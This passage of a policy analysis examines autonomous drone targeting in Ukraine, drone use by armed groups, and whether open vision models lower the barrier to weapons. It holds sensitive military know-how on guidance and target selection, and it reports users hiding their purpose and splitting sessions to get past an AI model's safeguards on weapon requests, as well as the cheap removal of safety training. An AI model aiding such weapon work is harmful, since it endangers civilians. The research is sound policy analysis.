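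Mykhailo Fedorov, who had just lost his post as defence minister, described a more general weapon in July 2026. He said a drone that chooses its own targets, with no radio link to a pilot, had been tested in strikes on Russian-occupied Crimea (Kramer, 2026, *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*). It was not in mass production. Fedorov is well placed to know, but he is also an enthusiast and named a company working on this weapon among those he might join. He did not specify what the drone looks for. Meduza noted in August that nobody had reported deaths from these tests.

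In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told New Scientist that in a 2024 trial his side had sent autonomous quadcopters to the front in what he called "Terminator Mode". Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* puts their number at ten. Toggweiler reports in *Ukraine*, an article for the Swiss news site Watson, that they killed soldiers and destroyed a truck.

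Kokhanovskyy said the drones were to attack anything they found in a set area, and that his company has not repeated the trial. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* notes that they had no video feed or other link, so the deaths must have been observed some other way, perhaps by a second drone overhead, as in the Bumblebee attack. Kokhanovskyy sells drones, and he made the claim at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. If the trial happened as he described, it is the clearest case in this war of software attacking people no human had individually chosen. Attacking anything in an area is a much cruder rule than attacking only soldiers, and it doesn't require a model that can distinguish soldiers from other targets.

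The claim also complicates statements about which deaths were the first. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, called the Zaporizhzhia deaths the first that experts attribute to a Russian drone with no human in the loop. CSIS analyst Kateryna Bondar called July's deaths the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone using an autonomous system, but CSIS's April report had already referred to civilian "casualties" from the V2U. Both statements can be true if the earlier casualties were wounded and survived.

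### How far autonomy has come

In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War judged that neither side was using AI drones at scale. Other evidence supported this judgment. Footage from early 2024 showed a Lancet locking on to an armoured vehicle and then swerving into a pile of debris. A Ukrainian manufacturer that had been testing machine vision for almost two years called the technology "raw" and found that the cameras on small drones could not recognise targets at 500 metres. Both armies had put more effort into drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, because these drones can't be jammed and need no AI.

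That judgement no longer holds for terminal guidance. By the end of 2025, NORDA alone had delivered five times as many guidance modules as the number of AI drones Ukraine began buying in 2024, and Russia fits basic terminal guidance to every mass-produced Molniya.

Autonomous target selection is still mostly at the testing stage. The institute's paper reported that Russia was launching 30 to 50 of its self-targeting drones a day, but in small test groups. Fedorov's weapon was not in mass production in mid-2026, and the Zaporizhzhia flights were also tests. *Ukranian Drones* found that human-flown drones were far more common than semi-autonomous ones and caused most battlefield wounds. Ukrainian technicians told its reporter that AI weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than a skilled pilot.

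This could change quickly. As DroneXL points out, Russia is now testing target selection on an aircraft that it already builds in large numbers.

The disagreement is partly about definitions. CSIS wrote in March 2025 that autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield" in Ukraine, and in April 2026 that Russia had likely fielded a fully autonomous system. The reports are a year apart and concern different armies, but they also apply different standards. The 2025 report used a demanding definition of an autonomous system, as one that pursues goals with little supervision in complex and unpredictable surroundings. It also quoted the narrower US Department of Defense definition of an autonomous weapon, as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

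No drone in this war clearly meets the more demanding definition of an autonomous weapon. The later V2Us and the July Molniya meet the Pentagon's definition if the Ukrainian findings are right, and the 2024 quadcopters meet it if Kokhanovskyy's account is true. Even a drone that can only look for propane tanks meets it. The Pentagon's definition is more useful for questions of responsibility because it depends on whether a human chose the target, not on how sophisticated the software is.

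### People, vehicles and fuel tanks

Most of the evidence concerns objects rather than people. The code that investigators have read covered petrol station equipment. NORDA's list of hits contains vehicles, guns and radars. The Bumblebee attack targeted a building, X-Drone's example is an oil tank, and the 70% figure for Avengers refers to equipment.

The evidence for software that detects people is weaker. Ukraine's defence ministry says outright that software does this, but only in general terms. CSIS says the V2U recognises "human activity", in the same unconfirmed sentence that mentions YOLOv5. Kokhanovskyy's drones reportedly killed soldiers, but by attacking everything rather than people specifically. No published analysis of recovered software has yet shown a class for people, and none of these accounts mentions a re-identification model.

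The public record probably understates the use of person detectors. Armies and manufacturers like to advertise destroyed tanks but are less keen to advertise software used to target people. Encryption also limits what is known. CSIS found that Ukrainian developers encrypt their onboard software so that Russia cannot copy it, and outsiders have therefore learned more about one poorly protected Russian drone than about any Ukrainian product.

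A Russian engineer claims to have hacked a Ukrainian Hornet drone. According to *Российские инженеры взломали мозг украинского дрона "Хорнет"* ("Russian engineers hacked the brain of the Ukrainian drone Hornet"; Mironov, 2026), published on a Russian state news site, his team made the drone's software fly simulated missions in which it found and destroyed targets. The engineer did not say what kind of targets.

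There are also technical reasons to think the imbalance is partly real. A person seen from the air covers far fewer pixels than a lorry, and detectors do much worse on small objects. People can also move and take cover, unlike fuel tanks. Drones don't need detection software to kill people, either. Fedorov attributes about 95% of Russian casualties along the front to drones, and in most of those attacks a pilot saw the victim through a camera.

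The table grades each case by how the public knows what the vision software does.

| System | What the software reportedly does | What it looks for | How this is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2U (Russia) | Searches for and selects targets | Vehicles, infrastructure, "human activity" | Inferred from hardware, missing modems and behaviour |
| V2U's network | Runs a trained YOLOv5 | As above | Reported by CSIS alone, basis not given |
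| Molniya, mass-produced (Russia) | Follows an object the operator has marked | Whatever stands out by contrast and motion | Reported by CSIS, basis not given |
| Molniya, Zaporizhzhia tests (Russia) | Picks an object at a chosen site | Petrol station equipment, probably propane tanks | Read from recovered software by Ukrainian specialists |
| Shahed variant and S-71M missile (Russia) | Possibly terminal guidance or target selection | Unknown | Inferred from the computer on board |
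| Lancet (Russia) | Refines the final approach | Armoured vehicles, among others | Stated by an operator; link to civilian software inferred |
| Underdog (Ukraine) | Follows an object the pilot has marked | Anything marked; listed hits are vehicles and equipment | Stated by the maker; a reporter watched a test |
| Bumblebee (Ukraine) | Follows an object the pilot has marked | A building, in the attack described | Stated by the maker and pilots |
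| X-Drone software (Ukraine) | Finds and hits a stationary target | Oil storage tanks, for example | Stated by the maker |
| Ukrainian systems in general | Recognise targets for a human to approve | Equipment and personnel | Stated by the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine |
| Drone tested in Crimea (Ukraine) | Chooses targets with no radio link | Not stated | Stated by a former minister |
| "Terminator Mode" quadcopters, 2024 (Ukraine) | Attack everything in a set area | Anything found there, including soldiers | Stated by the maker |
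| Hornet (Ukraine) | Finds and destroys targets | Not stated | Russian claim to have read recovered software |

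## Recorded and attempted uses by armed groups and private individuals

Armed groups on several continents fly explosive drones, but no published case so far shows any of them guiding a weapon with an openly released vision model. Free person detectors ought to matter more to insurgents and lone attackers than to Russia or Ukraine, because an army at war can pay engineers to train its own models and they usually can't, but the public record doesn't yet show this.

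Warnings about "AI drones" in terrorist hands tend to merge three claims that need separate evidence:

1. The group flies armed drones.
2. Its drones carry automatic guidance, meaning that software steers by what the camera sees, with or without a human choice of target.
3. That guidance runs on an openly released model.

A drone that flies to fixed coordinates by satellite navigation supports only the first claim, since it recognises nothing on the way.

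### Groups that fly drones by hand

Islamic State West Africa Province, which fights mainly in north-east Nigeria, carried out seven drone attacks between January and October 2025, up from one in 2024, according to government figures cited in the UN Security Council's *Thirty-seventh report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team* (2026). The group made more than 500 attacks of all kinds in those ten months, so it used drones in fewer than 1.5% of them.

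ADF Magazine, a US military publication on African security, describes the same trend across the Sahel, where weak import controls make commercial drones easy to get. It quotes an estimate that drone incidents by non-state groups in Africa double or triple every year. It also reports that online instructions have helped groups turn drones into "guided aerial munitions", though "guided" probably means that a pilot steers them.

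The UN monitoring team found terrorist groups more proficient with artificial intelligence, "primarily in propaganda", but saw no step change in capability. Its information ends on 15 December 2025, so it doesn't cover any cases in 2026. A United Nations (2026) summary of a Security Council meeting on Islamic State lists drones and advanced AI in one sentence, among several technologies that the group increasingly uses, but that sentence is not a report of AI-guided drones.

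Mexican cartels have used explosive drones against each other since 2020, according to Robotics Press' *Conflict Assessment*, an unsigned digest that cites the investigative outlet InSight Crime and the Mexican defence ministry. Hezbollah in Lebanon, resistance forces in Myanmar and guerrilla factions in Colombia have also used drones in attacks. As far as is publicly known, people steered those drones or set their destinations before launch.

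One apparent exception is the *Global Drone Threat Report 2026* (2026) from DroneSec, a company that tracks drone incidents. It records the appearance of AI-assisted or autonomous targeting in first-person-view drones, which pilots fly using video from the drone's own camera. But the report pools military, criminal and security cases from 2025, so the war in Ukraine could account for the whole finding.

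### The Houthis and a weapons cell in northern Yemen

The Houthis, who control much of northern Yemen, have far better equipment than the groups above. Conflict Armament Research, which traces weapons through war zones, examined more than 800 missile and drone components seized in the Red Sea in 2024 and 2025. Its report, *Analysing Houthi Missile Components*, finds a continuing supply of Iranian material and a reliance on multipurpose parts. Experts quoted by AlTaher (2026), in *Houthis expand arsenal with drones and missiles from Iran*, call the growing arsenal a "direct threat" to shipping and infrastructure.

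Some Houthi anti-ship missiles home in on ships by themselves, but this kind of homing predates neural-network detectors by decades and doesn't need them. Tracing components can show who made a chip, and sometimes who bought it, but not what software ran on it.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a cell in northern Yemen that used the company's Claude models in place of human software engineers while working on two missile programmes and a guided rocket meant to home in on its target in the last phase of flight. Anthropic does not name the Houthis. Its safeguards blocked many but not all of the cell's requests, partly because the members hid their purpose and split the work across sessions. The cell test-fired the rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong.

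Anthropic names no vision model in this case. It does say that the cell used an adapted open-source autopilot in the weapon, but that software controls flight and does not recognise anything.

### A freelance team in Russia

Another case from the same Anthropic report comes closest to all three claims. In mid-May 2026, a small freelance team in Russia that also did civilian work set out to build a swarm of explosive drones. The team was not an armed group, and Anthropic assessed that it was not a state body either. The drones' onboard software could select targets and order detonation without human involvement, and one of its target classes was "person".

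This is the most specific evidence yet that anyone has built a person-detection class into a weapon, since no published analysis of software recovered in Ukraine has shown one. The weapon was a prototype, and the team had tested its software in simulation and loaded code onto real circuit boards. Anthropic does not report any flight.

The team also trained a classifier on combat footage to label targets "enemy" or "friendly", with Russian systems counted as friendly. Neither label is correct for a civilian, which makes this classifier cruder than the fighter-or-civilian one in the earlier base-rate example.

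Anthropic does not say whether the classifier started from released weights. A small team on rented hardware very probably would start there because it saves so much work, but that is a guess based on what such teams usually do. The team's independence is also uncertain, because its members claimed funding from the Russian defence ministry and two state technology funds, a claim Anthropic could not verify. The Molniya began similarly, in volunteers' garages, before the state took it up.

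Both cases came to light only because the people involved used a commercial chatbot whose provider could see their sessions. Someone who downloads a detector and runs it offline leaves no such record, so the known cases are skewed towards people who needed help from a hosted general-purpose model.

### What private individuals have built

One recent plot by a lone attacker involved a drone but no known vision software. On 1 May 2026, a court in Phoenix, Arizona, sentenced a man for planning, while still a minor, an Islamic State-inspired attack on the city's Pride parade. He meant to use what he called a "bomb drone" against the fleeing crowd. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, says it is still unclear whether he meant to crash the drone into people or drop something on them.

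People who have put vision software on drones were mostly demonstrating that it could be done. In March 2024 Luis Wenus, an entrepreneur and engineer, wrote on X that he and another engineer, Robert Lukoszko, had set up a small commercial drone to chase people "as a game", using an object-detection model to find them. Live Science's *AI drone that could hunt and kill people built in just hours* reports his claim that the work took only a few hours and his warning that public events have no defence against such a drone. Training a detector from scratch takes longer than that, so he almost certainly used a ready-made one.

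This is decent evidence that a competent engineer can quickly connect an existing detector to an existing drone, though it rests on Wenus's own account. The drone carried no explosive, and a short chase is weak evidence of how it would perform at long range, in bad light or under jamming.

In early 2025 an engineer who calls himself STS 3D posted videos of a motorised rifle mount that aimed and fired on spoken commands. Coverage of the "AI gun" focused on OpenAI's speech service, which interpreted his commands. In one clip described by LatestLY, he told the system to track the colour black and it fired at black balloons. Tracking a colour does not require a person detector, and hobbyists were doing it long before modern neural networks.

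OpenAI cut Wenus off, Gizmodo reported in *OpenAI Shuts Down Developer Who Made AI-Powered Gun Turret*. The company told Tangermann, in *OpenAI Cuts Off Engineer Who Created ChatGPT-Powered Robotic Sentry Rifle*, that it had "proactively identified this violation" and ordered Wenus to stop. OpenAI could cut him off because it hosted the speech model, but nobody could have withdrawn a detector that he had already downloaded.

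Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* measured effort more carefully. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, split the job of finding and following one person through an office into five tasks, such as mapping the rooms and spotting the person from a reference photograph. Its staff, who were AI experts but not full-time roboticists, first solved the tasks with help from coding agents, then tested 15 general models on them. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched or beat the staff's results on four tasks in its best runs, and on three on average.

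On the real drone, Fable 5's software followed a person more closely than the staff's version did, but it also flew the drone into a wall that it had misidentified as a doorway. OODA Loop's *AI wrote the code to make a $100 drone stalk a person* summarises a news report on what appears to be the same evaluation. The drone flew slowly in a single office, close enough for faces to be easy to see. In the drone footage tests described earlier, even recognising a person by build and clothing failed about half the time from 120 metres up.

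### Why groups have had little reason to automate

A human pilot already does the job of a detection and tracking model well. CTC Sentinel's *From the Editors* introduces an article by the technology writer David Hambling, who argues that DJI's Mavic quadcopters, racing drones and long-range Shahed types already let non-state groups carry out precision strikes. A pilot recognises targets better than a small detector does, can change his mind, and brings back video for the propaganda that these groups put so much work into.

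Automatic guidance mostly solves problems that insurgents don't yet have. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) gives two reasons for automating the last few hundred metres of flight: the defender may jam the video link, and the drone may close on the target too fast for a person to steer. The first reason doesn't apply at an outpost without jammers, and the second mostly doesn't apply to a parked lorry. Researchers quoted by ADF Magazine are still urging governments in the Sahel to buy any anti-drone equipment. Ukrainian officials and manufacturers report large gains in hit rate, but on a front full of jammers, so a group attacking an undefended camp would gain much less.

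Groups that do face jamming can use fibre-optic drones, a simpler option that both armies in Ukraine have favoured. DroneSec recorded growing use of these drones in 2025.

Automation is also unreliable without skilled developers. In the same Anthropic study, general models wrote software to steer a simulated drone into a vehicle that a human had already marked. The best model hit a parked, brightly coloured car on 80% of launches. That fell to 47% when the car moved at road speed and to 8% when its colour blended into the surroundings. No model could reliably hit vehicles that were camouflaged, dodging or surrounded by decoys. Specialist companies do better, as the Ukrainian module that chased a car for half an hour showed. A small group without specialists would probably get results closer to the models', and it would lose a drone and an explosive charge with every miss.

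### What could change that

If Sahelian armies take the researchers' advice and buy jammers, they will protect their outposts but also give their opponents a first real reason to automate their drones. Those opponents would probably adopt fibre-optic drones first, since they are simpler. Pilots also take time to train and armies hunt them, so a group that is losing pilots, or that wants to launch many drones at once, has more to gain from software than one with plenty of volunteers.

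A group may also get automatic guidance without building it or downloading a model. Tens of thousands of Ukrainian guidance modules are now in use, and some will be captured, stolen or sold on. A state sponsor could also supply modules, and the Houthis already have a supply line from Iran. Rules on the public release of models would not prevent this.

Well-resourced armed groups would probably be the first to adopt vision guidance, and hydrogen fuel is a rough precedent. Conflict Armament Research found signs of hydrogen-powered drones in Yemen, and its *Hydrogen-powered Houthi drones* concluded that cost, safety and technical barriers might deter other groups, but that well-resourced ones like the Houthis might be trying to overcome them. After its first use, vision guidance could spread faster than hydrogen fuel because copying software costs almost nothing.

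A sparse record up to late 2026 also doesn't predict much about the next few years. *On the Horizon*, published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, finds that terrorist drone use tends to stay much the same for long periods and then change in rapid bursts. It argues that developments in Ukraine are lowering the barriers to the next burst.

### What would prove a case

To show that a group had used an open model, investigators would need the software itself, as Ukrainian specialists had with the Molniya that struck Zaporizhzhia. The clearest evidence would be a model file identical to a published one. If the model had been fine-tuned, only its design might match, which would leave the same doubt as the report that the V2U runs YOLOv5. Leftover object classes would also help, since a weapon that could recognise teddy bears and toasters, which are on the standard COCO list, would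 almost certainly be running the public version.

Seized laptops, court testimony or a developer's own account could also settle the question, but the bodies that watch these groups most closely are not set up to find such evidence. The UN team relies largely on what governments report to it, and Conflict Armament Research follows physical parts through their supply chains. Investigators trace an onboard computer by its serial number and, usually, a sales record, but a downloaded model has neither.

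## Whether open vision models lower the barrier to weapons more than general models do

Finding a published detector on an armed group's drone would show investigators where the software came from, but a regulator would also need to know whether the group could have built the drone without it. If an older technique would have worked as well, withholding the model would not have stopped the group. The same question applies to the chatbots and coding agents that people now use to write software, and the answer depends a great deal on who is building the weapon.

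### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define marginal risk as the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with closed models or older technology. In one of their examples, an open language model can give accurate facts about dangerous pathogens, but so can the internet, so the facts alone add little risk.

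Their method comes from threat modelling in computer security and has six steps. Applied to a small drone that finds and strikes people, it looks like this:

1. Threat: state who would do what, and with which resources. An army with engineers and a man in a garage pose different threats even if they download the same file.
2. Existing risk: establish how much harm is possible without open models. Pilots already kill people with drones by watching a video feed, and in Ukraine they do so in very large numbers.
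3. Existing defences: count what already stops attacks, such as explosives laws, police work and jammers.
4. Added risk: look for evidence that the open model makes an attack possible, cheaper or harder to stop, after allowing for those existing risks and defences.
5. Ease of defence: ask how quickly defenders could adapt to whatever is new.
6. Uncertainty: list the assumptions, including guesses about how fast the technology will improve.

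Estimates of the added risk should account for defences such as jamming. Software that removes the need for a radio link adds risk wherever people rely on jammers, but much less where a remote pilot would have got through anyway.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. They also assessed two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk of open models low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the new ones too. That was in early 2024, and both sides have much stronger tools now. They judged the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image generators had made such pictures easy for non-experts to produce, victims had already suffered, and the software ran on an ordinary phone or laptop, so nobody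 could stop it spreading.

Person detectors, like the image generators, are small, cheap to run and impossible to recall once released. Harm from the generated images is extensively documented, but there is little documented harm from the detectors. The paper is about foundation models, which are large and general-purpose, but its six steps don't depend on a model's size.

How much an openly released detector adds also depends on whether the builder can make the rest of the weapon. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the detector raises a builder's chance of getting usable vision software from 50% to 90%, and that the chance of completing the rest is independent of this. A wartime workshop with an 80% chance of completing the rest would go from a 40% chance of overall success to 72%. A lone individual with a 2% chance of completing it would go from 1% to 1.8%. The detector multiplies both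 builders' chances of success by 1.8, but it adds 32 percentage points for the workshop and only 0.8 for the individual. Saying that open models nearly double the risk would be accurate for both builders but would badly mislead anyone worried about lone individuals.

Kapoor and colleagues warn that the framework alone is not enough to decide whether to release a model, because it does not include a comparison of the risk with the benefits. For person detectors, those benefits include safer cars and faster rescues.

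### The argument that open vision models matter more

The argument that small vision models are more worrying than chatbots has four premises: the models supply a function that the weapon itself needs; they run offline on cheap computers; no provider can refuse requests, monitor use or withdraw the models; and a little new data is enough to adapt them to a new task. All four are at least partly true, but there is an objection to each that weakens it.

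#### They supply a function the weapon itself needs

A language model can help someone write a weapon's software, but unlike a person detector, it doesn't normally run on the weapon itself. A published detector can find people as soon as it is downloaded, though not always well.

The objection is that most weapon guidance now in use works without an open vision model. The mass-produced Molniya drone uses simple contrast tracking, which CSIS describes as a deliberate choice to favor robustness and low computing needs over recognition. Builders can also buy guidance ready-made. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes a module with a camera, a small computer and software for about $50 to $100, and told CSIS that dozens of drone manufacturers already fit it. X-Drone, described in the section on Ukraine, has delivered more than 30,000 AI-enhanced weapons, according to DroneXL (2026). The American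 drone maker Skydio first wrote its tracking software in 2014 for consumer drones that filmed athletes, and later developed it into target recognition for reconnaissance.

Most of these substitutes still need a person to mark the target. The crude alternative is to attack anything found in an area, as the Ukrainian quadcopters reportedly did in 2024, but a commander with his own troops or civilians nearby would have good reason to avoid that.

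ZIR, another Ukrainian company, sells a kit that detects targets automatically. The company's list of target types includes infantry and civilian cars as well as tanks and artillery, which is more specific than anything the Ukrainian defence ministry has published about an onboard system. CSIS reports that the company trained the model on "open-source data", presumably pictures from public sources. It doesn't report whether the company started from released weights, or why the list includes civilian cars. Detecting civilian cars could help an operator either avoid or attack them.

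So the premise is strong for autonomous target selection and weak for terminal guidance, which is far more widely used.

#### They run offline on cheap computers

DroneXL notes that the Ukrainian guidance systems often run on boards like the Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist computer that sells for tens of dollars. The small Nvidia computers found in Russian drones cost a few hundred. A detector with a few million parameters fits on either, but a leading language model with hundreds of billions is too large for both. A drone can't use a hosted model on a jammed battlefield because it can't reach the server. CSIS says this is why Russian drones have to carry their own processors.

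The computer accounts for only part of a weapon's price. The first Molniyas reportedly cost about $300 each, the versions with better optics and a satellite link cost about $5,000, and the Lancet costs around $50,000. Free software saves development costs but barely changes these prices.

Fitting the parts together takes longer than obtaining them. ZIR is a specialist company with a finished kit that includes presets for common drones, but it still needs several weeks to a month to install the kit on a new type of drone because each type needs manual adjustment. An amateur starting from a downloaded model would probably need longer and might never get it to work.

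Recognition software can achieve little alone, as the case of Kronshtadt, a Russian maker of large military drones, shows. The company worked with a state aviation institute to develop a system for retraining neural networks on new drone footage, so it had access to the relevant expertise. But Ukrainian forces repeatedly shot down its Orion drones, and specialists who examined the wreckage found no computer capable of running advanced onboard AI. Kronshtadt had promoted drone swarms since 2021, but CSIS found no evidence that it ever fielded one. By August 2025, industry observers thought it was heading for bankruptcy.

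Explosives are the other constraint. Governments control them and police look for people trying to get them, and no software release changes that. Builders also have to test the weapon, and each failure uses up hardware and may attract attention.

These objections to the premise apply strongly to a builder who lacks explosives, airframes, test ranges and technicians, but hardly at all to one who already has them, such as an army in its fifth year of war. For such an army, software can be among the last things missing, and the gain from having it may be large. Operators told CSIS that most small, cheap piloted drones succeed on 10% to 15% of missions, and that even highly skilled pilots reach only 30% to 50%. Soldiers can learn to use the automated systems in half an hour to a day. However, that benefit comes from automatic guidance as a whole, and a contrast tracker would provide most of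 it.

#### No provider can refuse, monitor or withdraw them

Kapoor and colleagues list five properties that set open models apart from closed ones: wider access, easier customisation, the ability to run locally, and the developer's inability to recall a released copy or to monitor its use. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration also concludes, in the *Public Safety* chapter of its report on open weights, that nobody can feasibly reverse a release.

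Keeping detectors closed might not have solved the problem, because a provider hosting one would have little evidence of a user's intent. A rescue team and an attacker could send the same photograph of a hillside, and unlike a chatbot request, it would not include a description of what the user wants. Kapoor and colleagues raise a similar difficulty for hosted language models that search for software flaws, where honest and malicious users ask for much the same thing.

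A closed release would still have kept the model off the drone, because a hosted detector is useless without a connection. The alternative would be locked software from a company that at least knows its customers. So open vision models do lower the barrier to weapons more than general models do, because the ability to run locally matters more for detectors than for chatbots. The usual reason given is the loss of monitoring, but that matters less for detectors.

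A capable state can train its own model, and Russia has. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* describes Platform-GNS, a state-built package for preparing image data and training and testing neural networks, including for detection and tracking. Its graphical interface requires no programming. A specialised version recognises ground targets from the air and runs on Russian processors. Defence companies, military organisations and universities get the package free, so they would have lost little if Ultralytics had never published anything.

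Yet the same study lists YOLO among the foreign models that Russian developers adapt for military use, so some evidently prefer public tools even when a free domestic alternative exists. Volunteers outside the defence industry may have no access to Platform-GNS. Withholding public models would mostly have affected these smaller builders.

That conclusion is about what would have happened if nobody had ever released a detector. Decisions today are about the next release, which adds much less risk. If the V2U does run YOLOv5, its makers were content with a model several generations old. Someone who needs only that level of performance gains nothing from YOLO27, so withholding it would not stop them. Kapoor and colleagues reach the same view of image generators, arguing that people would go on misusing the old ones even if every future model had perfect safeguards. Much of the disagreement about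 open vision models comes from one side judging the next release while the other judges everything released since about 2015.

#### A little new data adapts them

Because fine-tuning needs few new examples, a developer can also repeat it often. CSIS found that Ukrainian companies favour small models and small data sets partly because they allow quick updates. In a related field, the makers of Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that recognises incoming drones and missiles by sound, need about a week to collect enough recordings of a new weapon to retrain their software.

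Even a small training set has to match the footage the model will analyse. In 2022, volunteers on the Avengers team, whose software now scans Ukrainian drone video, gathered and labelled footage from fixed cameras along main roads and trained models to spot Russian vehicles. The models became much less useful when Russian forces withdrew from the north and vehicles stopped moving freely along roads. Drone footage showed the same vehicles from other angles and at other sizes and resolutions. No commercial product could analyse it, so the team had to write labelling standards, recruit volunteers and private companies to draw bounding boxes, and build a separate test set with camouflaged and netted vehicles.

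The models also need repeated retraining because each side keeps changing its decoys and camouflage. Ukrainian engineers retrain theirs on new footage, and Russia has recognised the same need. In 2025 its defence minister ordered a central database of drone strikes, and the CSIS study reports that video from the database is used to train new models.

Some of the training data is free. ZIR's reported training set came from public sources, and soldiers on both sides post a great deal of video. Public footage can probably produce a model that works passably on common vehicles in daylight, but it won't keep the model working after the other side changes its camouflage. A published detector therefore gives everyone the same starting point, but builders with a steady supply of new footage then pull ahead, and hardly anyone outside an army has such a supply.

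### What general models add

In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024), writing at OpenAI, argues that general models pose the greater danger. His concern is how states judge each other's intentions. He defines convertibility cost as the effort of turning a civilian technology to military use, including further research, testing and fitting it to military hardware. He argues that general models lower this cost because they can already do so many things. A model that handles customer questions can also analyse intelligence, and one that plans deliveries can also plan military supply. He considers narrow models harder to repurpose.

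Person detection fits this argument poorly because, although the detector is narrow, it does the same thing in a shop and on a battlefield, so finding people requires almost no conversion. The remaining costs, such as testing and military hardware, also limit the premises above. Hickey's point works better for breadth, since a detector contributes one function to one kind of weapon, while a language model can help with the programming, the planning and the reports.

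#### Expertise on demand

By 2026 the most important of those contributions is probably engineering. Coding agents, which are language models that write, run and correct software with little supervision, do work that a small group once had to hire people to do. The weapons cell in northern Yemen used Claude this way.

General models working as agents can help with some of the obstacles that a free detector doesn't remove. Integrating the parts and working out what went wrong in a test are both partly programming problems. But agents can't supply explosives, and the guidance software that general models wrote in Anthropic's simulations was reliable only against easy targets.

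Coding agents therefore complement open detectors more than they compete with them. A free detector is of little use to someone who can't write the software around it, and a coding agent can write that software. This means the marginal risk of an old detector can rise even when no new detector is released. A 2020 model is more useful to someone with a 2026 coding agent than it was to the same person in 2020.

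Without published detectors, an AI agent would have to help its user collect pictures and train a model from scratch, which would take longer and need more computing power. This would still be possible, because textbooks and research papers describe the whole process and public image collections provide pictures.

#### Staff work

Language models also have a military use that doesn't directly involve weapons. When planning and carrying out a mission, Russian commanders spend more than 55% of their time drafting, presenting and getting approval for documents, according to an analysis cited in the CSIS study of Russian command. A model that summarises reports and searches archives would save some of that time.

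It is unclear whether Russia's army already uses an open-weight language model. The study's summary says Russian developers are actively adapting Mistral, Qwen and LLaMA, which are French, Chinese and American open-weight models, for military use. The body of the study is more cautious and treats military language models mostly as a likely next step. It reports no certified tool in operational use and no public evidence of formal partnerships between Russia's big technology companies and the defence ministry. Its evidence about which models Russians favour comes from the civilian job market, where startups and research groups work with the open foreign models and large companies work with Russian ones such as GigaChat. A later CSIS review, from April 2026, states more flatly that Russia builds government and military applications on Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek.

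Russian assessments of the technology suggest why the cautious version of the claim is more believable, at least for the front line. On the usual readiness scale, from 1 (a basic idea) to 9 (a system proven in use), they put image and sound processing at 6 to 9 and text processing at 1 to 3. Russia began with vision because it had plenty of video and could see at once whether a strike had worked, whereas it's much harder to judge a summary of an intelligence report.

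The United States also adopted computer vision before language models. Its Maven system, in development since 2017, relied mainly on computer vision and has only recently added the leading language models, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Maven sped up targeting in the war with Iran, where American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. The Carnegie Endowment's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* describes American military AI as still mostly narrow applications that help people process data, and concludes that the faster pace of strikes has not brought strategic success.

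#### Refusal

Hosted general models have a safety advantage over open detectors because the provider can read a request, refuse it and close the account. Even partial refusal, which the Yemeni cell encountered, slows an attacker, and each attempt leaves a record.

Blocking a service does not always stop people from using it. Russian units used Discord, an American chat service, to stream drone video and coordinate attacks. The Russian government blocked it in 2024, but the CSIS study found that many soldiers kept using it through virtual private networks, which disguise their location.

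Open-weight language models can't refuse in any lasting way, because users can remove their safety training. Researchers did this to a mid-sized version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200, according to a study that NTIA cites. A detector has no safety training to remove. A policy concerned with refusal should therefore separate open models from hosted ones, rather than vision models from general ones. Size still makes some difference, since the strongest open language models need a server, which a ministry can easily buy, while a detector runs on almost anything.

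#### Detectors that take written instructions

The distinction between vision models and general models is also becoming less clear. Ordinary detectors recognise a fixed list of classes, but newer ones can draw boxes around whatever matches a written description because their training linked images with text. Many of them build on CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well an image fits a caption. Kapoor and colleagues list CLIP as an open foundation model.

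Detectors that accept written prompts weaken the objection that field data is scarce, because a user can describe a new object in words before collecting any labelled pictures of it. How much this helps in practice is uncertain. These models generally need more computing power than standard detectors, and they may struggle with very small figures, as the tracker built on a general model did. A written prompt for "soldier" also describes only appearance.

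The change makes it harder for regulators to define which models a rule should cover. A rule written for "general-purpose models" might cover a text-prompted detector but not an ordinary detector that finds people more reliably.

### The gap in the policy debate

Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that governments' policy on the military risks of AI has wrongly focused on whether models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They consider that danger hypothetical, whereas armies already use AI for surveillance and for choosing targets, where mistakes kill civilians.

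NTIA's chapter is a fair example of what they mean. It assesses the public-safety risks of open weights from cyberattacks and the unconventional weapons just listed, but not from drones or targeting. The report's focus on large models doesn't fully explain the omission. NTIA recognised that specialised tools for designing proteins and genes could be dangerous well below the report's threshold of 10 billion parameters, and recommended discussing sufficiently capable ones alongside the large models. It made no such exception for vision models, such as the YOLO26 family, whose largest model is about 1/180 of the threshold size.

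*Mind the Gap* supports concern about small vision models only indirectly. It is mainly about commercial foundation models and the personal data in their training sets, which Khlaaf and colleagues fear could help an adversary track and target particular people. They observe that current proposals, such as thresholds based on computing power, fail to cover narrow models built for one military purpose, and that such models can be better than general models at that task. They recommend keeping personal data out of commercial models and perhaps separating military systems from commercial ones altogether. They call the case for restricting the release of weights unsubstantiated, partly because attackers can copy much of a closed model's behaviour by querying it.

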